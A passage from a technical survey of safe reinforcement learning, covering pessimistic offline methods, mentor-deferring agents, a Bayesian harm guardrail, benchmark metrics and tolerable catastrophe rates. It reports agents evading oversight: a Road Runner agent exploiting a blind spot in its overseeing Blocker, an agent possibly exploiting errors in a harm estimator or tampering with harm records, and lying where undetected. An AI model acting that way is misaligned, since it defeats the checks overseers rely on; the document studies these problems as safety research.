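where c_max is the largest cost per step, C the coverage coefficient, m the number of network parameters, D the number of layers, n the number of records and ξ the chance that the bound fails. The theorem does not cover the policy after the second phase, which is the one the agent uses. For that policy, Yang and colleagues assume that the model retains what it learned about safety, and they add a cost penalty to discourage it from forgetting.

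The bound is also very loose. In the experiments γ was 0.995, so 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000. For a network with 20,000 parameters in three layers, a million records and perfect coverage, the expression comes to about 31,000 times c_max if the constant is 1, but the expected discounted cost can never exceed 200 times c_max. Yang and colleagues say such bounds may be loose for deep networks.

The LexiSafe driving experiment gives some practical support for the ordering. A version of LexiSafe with several costs first reduced crashes, then reduced speeding, and then raised the reward while keeping both costs within their limits. When a learner instead subtracted weighted costs from the reward, raising the weight on crashes from 10 to 5,000 did not reliably reduce crashes.

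### Shielding a policy that stays near the data

Galesloot and colleagues' shield, described earlier, blocks actions whose worst-case probability of failure exceeds a threshold. They combine it with the offline method SPIBB, which copies the policy that collected the data wherever the data contain only a few records of an action, and maximizes the return elsewhere. Without a shield, SPIBB is only as safe as the policy it copies. Galesloot and colleagues therefore remove the blocked actions from that policy too, and divide those actions' probability equally among the permitted ones.

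The shield's guarantee holds only if every state has at least one action that passes the threshold. If a state has no such action, the implementation allows the actions closest to the threshold, a case the guarantee does not cover.

In a simplified Pacman game, the largest of the four test tasks, the ten worst repetitions with the shield averaged better than the full set of repetitions without it, for every dataset size. On some tasks, however, the shielded version of the data-collecting policy performed worse as the dataset grew. More data narrow the probability intervals, so more actions pass the shield's fixed threshold, just as the cost-pessimistic learner uses B more often with more data.

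### When the data contain few or no violations

If a dataset contains no violations, every recorded cost is zero. A method that estimates B's average cost from 500 clean records therefore gives an estimate of zero. The multiplier falls to zero, and the learner chooses B every time. CPQ does not prevent this, because it raises the costs of unfamiliar actions and B is familiar. The feasibility methods have the same problem, since h equals −1 in every record. Tayal and colleagues note that existing offline methods often struggle when unsafe transitions are scarce or missing.

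An upper bound on the catastrophe rate based on the number of records allows for unseen catastrophes, but it may leave the learner with no acceptable policy. If A and B each have 500 records without a catastrophe and the learner doesn't know that A is safe, the bound is 0.6% for both, about 60 times the rate the designer allows. Showing with 95% confidence, from data alone, that A meets the designer's limit would take about 30,000 such records of A.

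Other knowledge can reduce that requirement, such as the list of unsafe states and possible transitions that Galesloot and colleagues' shield starts with. A graded margin such as V-OCBF's ℓ can also help, because a vehicle's records contain its distance from obstacles even if it has never hit one. But a margin helps only where danger approaches gradually, and with B it does not.

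## How do agents designed to avoid catastrophe differ in objective and guarantee?

A limit on cost protects only against harms that someone has defined as costs. Several theorists have asked what an agent can guarantee when the catastrophe has never happened and perhaps nobody can describe it in advance. Most of their designs let the agent defer to a mentor, and their theorems concern the probability of catastrophe itself.

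### A pessimist that respects precedent

The world-models of Cohen and Hutter's agent predict the next observation and reward from the entire history so far. The world may therefore change over time and never return to the same state. The agent assigns a prior probability to every model in a countable class and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

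1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected discounted reward among these models is highest. This figure is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
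4. It defers to the mentor if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it acts.

In step 2, this agent maximizes a worst-case expected return, as the robust planner does, but over a different set of models. Its safety comes from the models in that set. For any event E that has never happened, the class contains the true model and a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Because their predictions match until E, the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until then. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin in its set, and any action that brings about E has a value of 0 in the twin. The agent then chooses an action with a positive pessimistic value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

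For every event E that a program can recognize within chosen limits on time and memory, Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of the twin. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. The designer needs to know only how hard E is to compute, whereas a robust MDP must already include the failure as a state.

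The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose that a long period of mentor-led action has brought the true model's probability close to 1, that specifying E takes 20 bits, and that each bit halves the prior. Then w_E is about one in a million, and limiting the failure probability to 1% requires 1 − β to be below about 1 in 100 million. The agent then keeps every model with a probability above that level, including the twins of harmless events, so it avoids a new cure for a disease as strongly as a new disaster of the same complexity.

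In a post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen questions how useful it would be at a safe level of β, since it might never do much better than a human. He also calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and warns that practical approximations might ruin the safety results. One reader noted that this kind of conservative agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

The agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long either takes. They note that traps make it impossible to bound regret, the shortfall against a reference policy, for environments in general. The proofs also assume that the agent's classes contain the true world and the mentor's true policy.

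### What the precedent covers

The theorem defines an event as a history that ends in an action, so the guarantee covers what the agent does, not the random outcome that follows. Once the mentor has used B in the two-action example, using B has a precedent. Suppose that no catastrophe has occurred yet and that, in the twin model, all rewards stop after the first catastrophe. With a discount factor of 0.99, always using B is still worth 0.909 in that model, compared with 0.9 for A, so this twin does not stop the agent from choosing B.

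As a partial remedy, Cohen suggests that taking an action with at least a given probability of causing E later is itself an event. "Taking an action with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe" has never happened until someone uses B, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid B if the mentor always did. The theorem covers this event only if it falls within the complexity limits, which is less certain when recognizing it requires predicting the distant future.

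A mentor who uses B even occasionally removes this protection. If the mentor uses B 1% of the time, its average reward is 0.90099, and an agent that matches this average must use B at least as often. (The performance result requires positive rewards, so the catastrophe would need a reward slightly above 0.) The safety theorem does not rule out the agent using B more often. Cohen and Hutter give a similar example, in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

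### Replacing the minimum with an adversary

Cohen's first post proposed using an adversary to approximate the search for the worst model. His later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, turns this into a training method. The adversary learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model.

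In the post's example, every lie in the training data receives the lowest reward. The most probable model may be that only detected lies are punished. But a model in which every lie is punished fits the same data, so the adversary can select it, and the agent learns not to lie even when nobody would notice. The agent can also try new kinds of lies during training, so they are familiar when it later encounters them in the world.

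This argument depends on the data. If one undetected lie in the records earned a high reward, the model that punishes every lie no longer fits perfectly. Training may also fail to find a damaging model even when one exists, and the post gives no bound on how often that happens.

Cohen concedes in the post that the agent cannot act if the adversary can find a plausible bad ending for every action. He suggests adding data on actions that turned out well, or being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying. The second remedy requires the designer to name the danger in advance, which was not necessary for the 2020 agent. Cohen describes excessive caution as "a graceful failure". That description is reasonable for a program that declines to answer a question, but not for a surgical robot that stops mid-operation.

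### Matching a safe mentor

Plaut and colleagues leave ordinary reward out altogether. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Over T steps, the regret is

R_T = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (agent's chance)

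As the number of steps T grows, both the expected total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help must approach zero. Standard online learning requires only that the average regret per step approach zero, which an agent can achieve even when a catastrophe is almost certain. Total risk can shrink over longer periods because the designer fixes T in advance and makes the agent ask for help more readily when T is larger.

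The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent takes the mentor's action for input x′ at input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This assumption is harder to satisfy when risk changes suddenly at a threshold. For instance, if the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, the input encoding would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

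Even with this assumption, the problem is unsolvable in general. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 queries and about 31,600 sections, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 97% of the sections. Each wrong guess carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 63,000, but the agent guesses wrong nearly half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about 2%. The chance for a mentor who knows the safe actions is 100%. In the worst case, the regret of any agent whose share of queries vanishes approaches 1.

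The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes a good learner makes on any sequence of inputs. Finite VC dimension, a weaker restriction on the class's complexity, is also enough if the inputs are not too concentrated.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor at random on a small share of steps, and also whenever the mentor has not demonstrated the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk that each one adds. For inputs described by n numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, there are about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each adding a risk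 of about T^(−2/(2n+1)). The total regret is therefore about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

| Numbers describing an input | Total regret over a million steps | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

With ten numbers, the same formula gives a regret of 1% only after 10^42 steps.

The two-action example is much easier because it has only one input. If the mentor always uses A, the agent never uses B, even though B has the higher reward, because whenever it considers B it finds no demonstration of B and asks the mentor. But regret measures safety only relative to the mentor. A mentor who always uses B has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 uses, and so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost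 always safe.

### Irreversible moves and ordinary reward

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* includes reward in the objective again. In its setting, each action can change which states the agent reaches later, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. In the paper's example, one untried action leads to high reward and another to low reward, in both cases forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no agent can tell which is which.

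Regret now compares the total reward of the mentor and the agent when each starts from the same state and follows its own path. Some earlier definitions compare the two along the agent's path, so an agent that has fallen into the bad state counts as successful because no action there is better than any other.

The proof splits the loss in reward into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in the states reached. To bound the first part, it treats small changes in the probabilities of the next state in the same way as risks of catastrophe. The result is

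regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × total catastrophe regret

where the second factor uses a sum over steps in place of the product. If this factor approaches zero, the average loss of reward per step does too. The inequality applies only to algorithms that avoid catastrophe in every environment that meets the assumptions.

Progress is again slow when inputs are complex, because the mentor's answers must cover the whole space of states. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The paper calls such detection a major open problem and says the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

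A capable mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking a mentor. If inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero. The approach requires a safe way to do nothing, which a car at motorway speed may not have.

### Being cautious about harm itself

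*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that can check any agent's actions without using reward. It estimates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if that limit exceeds a threshold.

The guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of the world. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit is valid at every step. This is because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never drops below δ times its prior. Cohen and Hutter's theorem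 relies on the same fact.

Suppose three theories about B are equally likely, with catastrophe rates of 0, 0.1% and 10%, and α is 0.01. The limit then has a confidence of about 97%. After 38 records without a catastrophe, the guardrail discards the 10% theory, and the limit for B falls to 0.1%. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per use, B remains blocked until there are about 4,600 clean records. If B's true rate is 0.1%, the chance of getting that many in a row is 1%. A lower confidence bound on reward would have favoured B much earlier.

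The method fails if the true theory is missing. If the only theories are 0 and 10%, each with a prior probability of one half, the limit falls to zero after 44 clean records and the guardrail allows B. The limit also applies to each decision separately, like the threshold in Galesloot and colleagues' shield, so it does not cap the total risk over a long period.

The experiment simulated a choice among ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level set off an explosion and ended the run. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Between these extremes, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all theories. The experiment shows the trade-off between safety and reward, but no clear practical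 advantage from using the cautious theory.

Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to compute the probabilities, limit excessive caution and allow for errors in a learned estimate. An agent might learn to exploit those errors. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. The guardrail can keep both and treat tampering with the records as harmful, but only if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

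### The guarantees side by side

| Approach | Quantity bounded | Period covered | Main assumptions | Mentor needed? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic offline learning | Shortfall in expected return from a covered policy | A run, often discounted | Good coverage and valid lower bounds | No | Rare disasters count only through the average |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Probability that the agent first causes a given event | The agent's lifetime | True world in the model class; limited complexity of the event | Yes | Intractable, and perhaps of little use at a safe β |
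| Catastrophe-avoiding online learning | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's | T steps | Local generalization and a learnable mentor policy | Yes | Many queries when inputs are complex |
| Extension to irreversible dynamics | Mentor's total reward minus the agent's | T steps without a reset | As above, with states fully observed | Yes | Very slow improvement when states are complex |
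| Bayesian guardrail | Probability of harm from a proposed action | Every decision, separately | True theory has a positive prior; a usable specification of harm | No | Excessive caution and heavy computation |

### Could either approach adopt the other's guarantee?

Changing the reward can turn an offline learner's guarantee into one about catastrophe. Suppose each recorded run consists of 1,000 uses and gets a reward of 1 if it contains no catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The expected return J is then the probability of a run without a catastrophe, and suboptimality is how far this probability is below that of the safest policy. For a single policy, reducing the Hoeffding penalty to 1% still takes about 15,000 recorded runs, or 15 million uses. With an exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes, it takes 299 runs, all without a catastrophe, to show with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below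 1%.

This reward also leaves out everything else the agent is supposed to achieve. Constrained offline learning avoids that problem by combining an ordinary reward with a pessimistic limit on cost. Neither method guarantees anything about a new kind of event that appears only after training, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers such events.

The extension to irreversible dynamics comes close to an offline guarantee because it compares the agent's reward with the mentor's, much as offline theory compares the learned policy with a policy that the data cover. It does not guarantee that the agent will do better than the mentor, whereas an offline learner can outperform the mediocre runs in its data by combining their good actions. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its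 mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses.

The two approaches can also share data. The same paper suggests that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the agent would no longer need the mentor to cover the whole space. But the records in that dataset would have to be as trustworthy as the mentor. Pessimistic offline learning tolerates records of bad actions, but the similarity check in catastrophe-avoiding learning uses no rewards, so a single record of B would count as a demonstration that B is safe on similar inputs. An offline system could also call a mentor wherever MOReL's simulated runs enter the "unknown" state.

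## What do the usual benchmarks measure, and what do they miss?

Theorems about expected return bound a different quantity from theorems about catastrophe, and researchers in the two areas also measure success differently. Papers on offline learning usually report an average return on a shared benchmark, a fixed collection of datasets and simulated tasks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a standard choice and the source of the hopper and half-cheetah data in the experiments described earlier. It pairs each dataset, typically a million recorded steps, with a simulator in which researchers can run the learned policy.

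### The normalized score

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a normalized score:

score = 100 × (average return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

The random return is the average over 100 episodes, or complete runs of the task, of an agent that picks every action uniformly at random. A random policy scores 0, an expert scores 100, and a policy that beats the expert scores above 100. For the walking robots, the expert is a policy trained by trial and error, while for other tasks it may be a hand-designed controller or an estimate of the highest possible return. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280 and an expert return of 12,135 for the half-cheetah, so an average return of 5,232 gives a score of 44.4.

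Any flaw in the reward function also affects the score. In the two-action example with a catastrophe payoff of 0, a random policy averages 0.9495 and the expert always chooses B. A policy that always chooses B therefore scores 100, and one that always chooses A, the safe action, scores −100.

If the catastrophe payoff is −1,000, the order reverses, and B's true score is −100. But a test of 50 uses of B has a 95% chance of containing no catastrophe, and then B scores 122 and appears to beat the expert. If one of the 50 uses ends in catastrophe, B scores about −4,300.

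A high score doesn't prove that the policy learned the task from its rewards. In one of the survival-instinct experiments, a hopper trained on zero rewards outscored one trained on the true reward. To separate the algorithm's contribution from the dataset's, a reader also needs the scores for plain imitation and for training on wrong rewards.

### A few episodes and a few training runs

Training depends on chance, so researchers repeat it with several random seeds, run each resulting policy for a few episodes, and average the results. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021), which introduced TD3+BC, used five training runs and ten episodes per evaluation. Keswani and colleagues (2026) used three runs and 20 episodes. *Peng's Q(λ)* used 100 episodes for D4RL's ant mazes. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and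 colleagues, 2023) averaged over three runs, 20 episodes and three cost limits, or 180 episodes in total.

If each episode independently has the same small chance of failure, the chance that a test contains no failures is as follows:

| Episodes | Failure rate of 1% | Failure rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 180 | 16% | 84% |

These figures are generous, because the episodes come from several policies and a user would deploy only one. If that policy fails in 1% of episodes, there is a 90% chance that ten episodes will include no failures.

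A failure during testing may barely change the average score. If 49 episodes score 100 and one scores 0, the average is 98, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

The ant mazes are an exception, because the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the percentage of successful episodes, and a score of 98 means that the ant failed 2% of the time. However, failure only means not reaching the goal, so we can learn little about harm from the score.

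### Good averages from unstable policies

Fujimoto and Gu compared each policy's worst score in ten test episodes at the end of training with its average score. Policies trained online with TD3, the algorithm TD3+BC builds on, typically had similar scores across episodes. The scores of offline policies, including those trained with TD3+BC, varied far more, so a policy with a reasonable average could still do badly in some episodes.

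Fujimoto and Gu suspect that this instability arises because the policies generalize poorly to states the data do not cover. Randomness in the policy does not explain it, since TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state. They argue that the instability casts doubt on using offline learning where safety is critical, and on reporting only the mean.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that performance varied considerably across the last ten evaluations of a training run. A researcher working online can keep training or return to an earlier version if a policy is unsatisfactory. An offline learner is supposed to produce a single policy without testing it, so the policy's quality may depend on when training stopped. Their main results average over those ten evaluations, which smooths out differences that would matter to a user.

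Variation between training runs is easier to find in published tables. Fujimoto and Gu report total scores over 15 tasks of 979 for TD3+BC and 975 for Fisher-BRC, another offline method. But the standard deviations between runs add up to 33 for TD3+BC and 108 for Fisher-BRC. On the hopper medium-expert dataset, Fisher-BRC scored 90.6 with a standard deviation of 43.3.

Careful tuning does not always remove these spreads. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC. They tuned ReBRAC, TD3+BC and IQL on four seeds and then tested the chosen settings on ten new ones. Many of the results were stable, such as ReBRAC's 112.3 ± 0.2 on expert data from a two-legged walking robot. Others were not:

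| Algorithm | Task and data | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Hopper, medium-replay | 55.1 | 31.7 |
| IQL | Walking robot, expert | 96.9 | 32.3 |
| TD3+BC | Robot hand opening a door, expert | 84.6 | 44.5 |
| ReBRAC | Ant in a large maze | 60.4 | 26.1 |

IQL's average of 96.9 looks close to expert performance, but the average alone doesn't show whether one policy in ten is useless. Nine policies scoring about 108 and a tenth scoring about 0 would produce that average and that standard deviation, though other combinations of scores would too.

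A small standard deviation between runs does not mean that each policy is reliable. Suppose every training run produces a policy that scores 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. If researchers test each policy for 100 episodes, their average scores will be around 90 with a standard deviation of only about 3, even though every policy fails in a tenth of its episodes.

### When a low average cost counts as safe

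D4RL has no explicit safety constraints, so Liu and colleagues built DSRL, the benchmark used in the earlier comparison of constrained methods. DSRL covers 38 simulated tasks and records a cost for each violation. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below the limit.

The rule ignores how the cost is distributed. Suppose the limit is 10, the value that Keswani and colleagues use for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and researchers test three policies for 20 episodes each:

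| Cost per episode | Average cost ÷ limit | Verdict | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in every episode | 0.90 | Safe | 9 |
| 0 in 19 episodes, 190 in one | 0.95 | Safe | 190 |
| 11 in every episode | 1.10 | Unsafe | 11 |

The second policy passes even though one of its episodes exceeds the limit 19-fold. The third fails because every episode is slightly over the limit. If a cost of 1 stood for an injury to a person, even the first policy would be unacceptable.

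Averaging over several limits can also hide violations. For the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Liu and colleagues train agents for limits of 20, 40 and 80 and average the three cost ratios. If an algorithm's policies have average costs of 30, 20 and 20 at those limits, its ratios are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their average is 0.75, so the algorithm counts as safe on that task despite exceeding the limit of 20 by half. Averaging over tasks can hide violations too. On nine driving tasks, imitating the safe runs gave an average cost ratio of 0.58, but the ratio on one task was 3.25.

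Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward and write that an agent must not violate any safety constraint, but their formal constraint limits average cost. They acknowledge that the field needs more sophisticated performance metrics.

One of their additional tests does address misleading luck. It relabels up to 10% of the high-cost runs in a dataset as low-cost and high-reward, much as a lucky set of records makes B look harmless. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this sharply reduced CPQ's reward and raised its cost. The test measures how sensitive an algorithm is to bad records, but it still summarizes the resulting policy by its average cost.

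Later papers still count a policy as safe if its average cost is below the limit. These include *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which aims at safety over long periods, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which is about learning under constraints. Keswani and colleagues train their policy to avoid violations in every state but evaluate it by average cost so that they can compare it with earlier methods. They state that their results therefore do not show that the policy satisfies the constraint in every state.

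### Counting every catastrophe

A benchmark that tests only the finished policy does not measure the harm an agent did while learning. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues counted catastrophes throughout training, with a target of zero. A human overseer decided what counted as a catastrophe and blocked any action that would be unacceptable even from a beginner.

The experiments used three Atari games. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down version of the game, blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining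 12 to 24 hours of training.

Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker shows why the length of the test matters. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. The agent had learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker did not recognize the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which reduced the death rate from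 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

"Trial without Error" also tested penalizing catastrophes instead of blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the paper measured how often the Blocker stopped the overseen Pong agent from taking a catastrophic action. The rate was 0.012 per episode, so a 50-episode test would have about a 55% chance of containing no such attempts.

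The cause appears to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns from new experience. An agent that has avoided a catastrophe for a long time gets no reminders of the penalty. Making the agent always choose its preferred action did not reduce the rate of attempts. Stopping learning reduced it to 0.003, and doing both reduced it to zero. While learning continued, the probability that the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent could therefore seem nearly perfect in a test and be dangerous soon afterwards.

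This kind of safety is expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker

For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. For an agent that attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, the same calculation gives about 110 days.

An offline learner causes no catastrophes during training because it never acts, but testing its policy may cause some. Fujimoto and Gu ran 10 test episodes every 5,000 steps over a million training steps, or 2,000 episodes per run. A policy that failed in 1% of episodes throughout would fail about 20 times in these tests, which would matter outside a simulator. Fu and colleagues warn that using such tests to choose an algorithm's settings makes expectations for real use too optimistic. They recommend tuning on one set of tasks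 and reporting results on another.

### Measures of the tail

Other measures describe bad outcomes more directly. Suppose a policy scores 100 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the remaining 1%:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average score | 99 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 90 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 0 |
| Failure probability per episode | 1% |
| Worst of 50 episodes | 0 with a probability of 39%, otherwise 100 |
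| Expected failures in 1,000 episodes | 10 |

A policy's worst score depends on how many episodes researchers run. If a policy scores 0 in 1% of episodes, its worst score has about a 10% chance of being 0 over 10 episodes, but is almost certain to be 0 over 500. A comparison is therefore fair only if each policy gets the same number of episodes. CVaR avoids that dependence but needs enough data in the tail. The worst 1% of 50 episodes, for example, is half an episode.

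Chan, Fishman and colleagues proposed a set of reliability metrics in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). The metrics measure both the spread of results and the average of the worst ones, and they apply to changes during training, differences between training runs, and differences between episodes of one fixed policy. Only the differences between episodes describe the risk to someone who uses a finished policy. The usual standard deviation between seeds measures differences between training runs.

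Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues addressed another weakness, the small number of training runs, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They recommend reporting an interval around each score, which researchers can calculate by repeatedly resampling the training runs. The interval helps researchers judge whether one algorithm is really better than another, but it describes uncertainty in the summary score, not the spread of scores across individual episodes. If every run in the sample scored 100, every resample will also score 100, so the interval will have zero width even if the algorithm can fail in ways the sample didn't include.

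Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons less sensitive to outliers but would conceal the kind of failure that matters here. If nine policies score 108 and one scores 0, the interquartile mean is 108. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles are more informative because they show the proportion of runs that exceed each score. In this example, the profile would show that only 90% of policies score above 50. Tarasov and colleagues include such profiles alongside their averages.

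### The case for average scores

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) uses the D4RL score, an average, because it allows direct comparison across tasks and datasets. An average is also the right measure of whether an algorithm achieves a high expected return, which most offline algorithms are designed to do.

Fu and colleagues add that the alternatives to simulation are unsuitable for a public benchmark, because tests on real systems are hard to standardize and estimates based only on recorded data are not yet reliable enough. In a 2017 competition on placing advertisements, such estimates could not statistically distinguish the top entries from the baseline, even with an exceptionally large dataset.

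Estimating a policy's average score usually takes fewer episodes than estimating how often it fails, if failures are rare. If the score has a standard deviation of 10 between episodes, the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 1.4. Estimating a failure rate of 1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10,000 episodes.

Limited time and money are a less convincing reason to run few evaluation episodes in a simulator. If Fujimoto and Gu had spent all 2,000 evaluation episodes of a training run on its final policy, they would have had an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 episodes on average, though they would have lost the record of progress during training. Researchers can also report the number of failures and the worst result next to the average without running extra episodes.

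Running more test episodes reveals only failures that the simulator can produce. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth, although such randomness matters in fields such as health care and finance. For example, if the simulator never produces the rare reaction that kills one patient in a thousand, no number of test episodes will include it.

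## What catastrophe rate is tolerable, and how can it be demonstrated?

Before testing a policy, someone has to decide how often it may cause a catastrophe. The limits in the work described so far differ widely. Galesloot and colleagues' shield allowed a risk of 20% on most of its tasks, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for an accident probability of 10⁻⁹. Industries with long experience of lethal risks have their own figures, but each is a rate for a particular kind of event per hour, per mile or per use, and means little without that unit.

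### What other industries accept

The best-known tolerable rate comes from civil aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it.

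The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes combined. Checking this total for every design was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

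The figure therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 conditions at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average. The FAA stresses that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules, including the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, have had an acceptable record in service.

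Industrial plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. A reactor's emergency shutdown acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the standard instead limits its probability of failing when needed, which for SIL 4 is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

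Road-vehicle standards don't set a single tolerable catastrophe rate for the whole car. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). A second standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, which is the more likely problem with a learned policy. The usual numerical comparison is with human drivers.

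| Standard or baseline | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | One failure condition that would kill two or more people |
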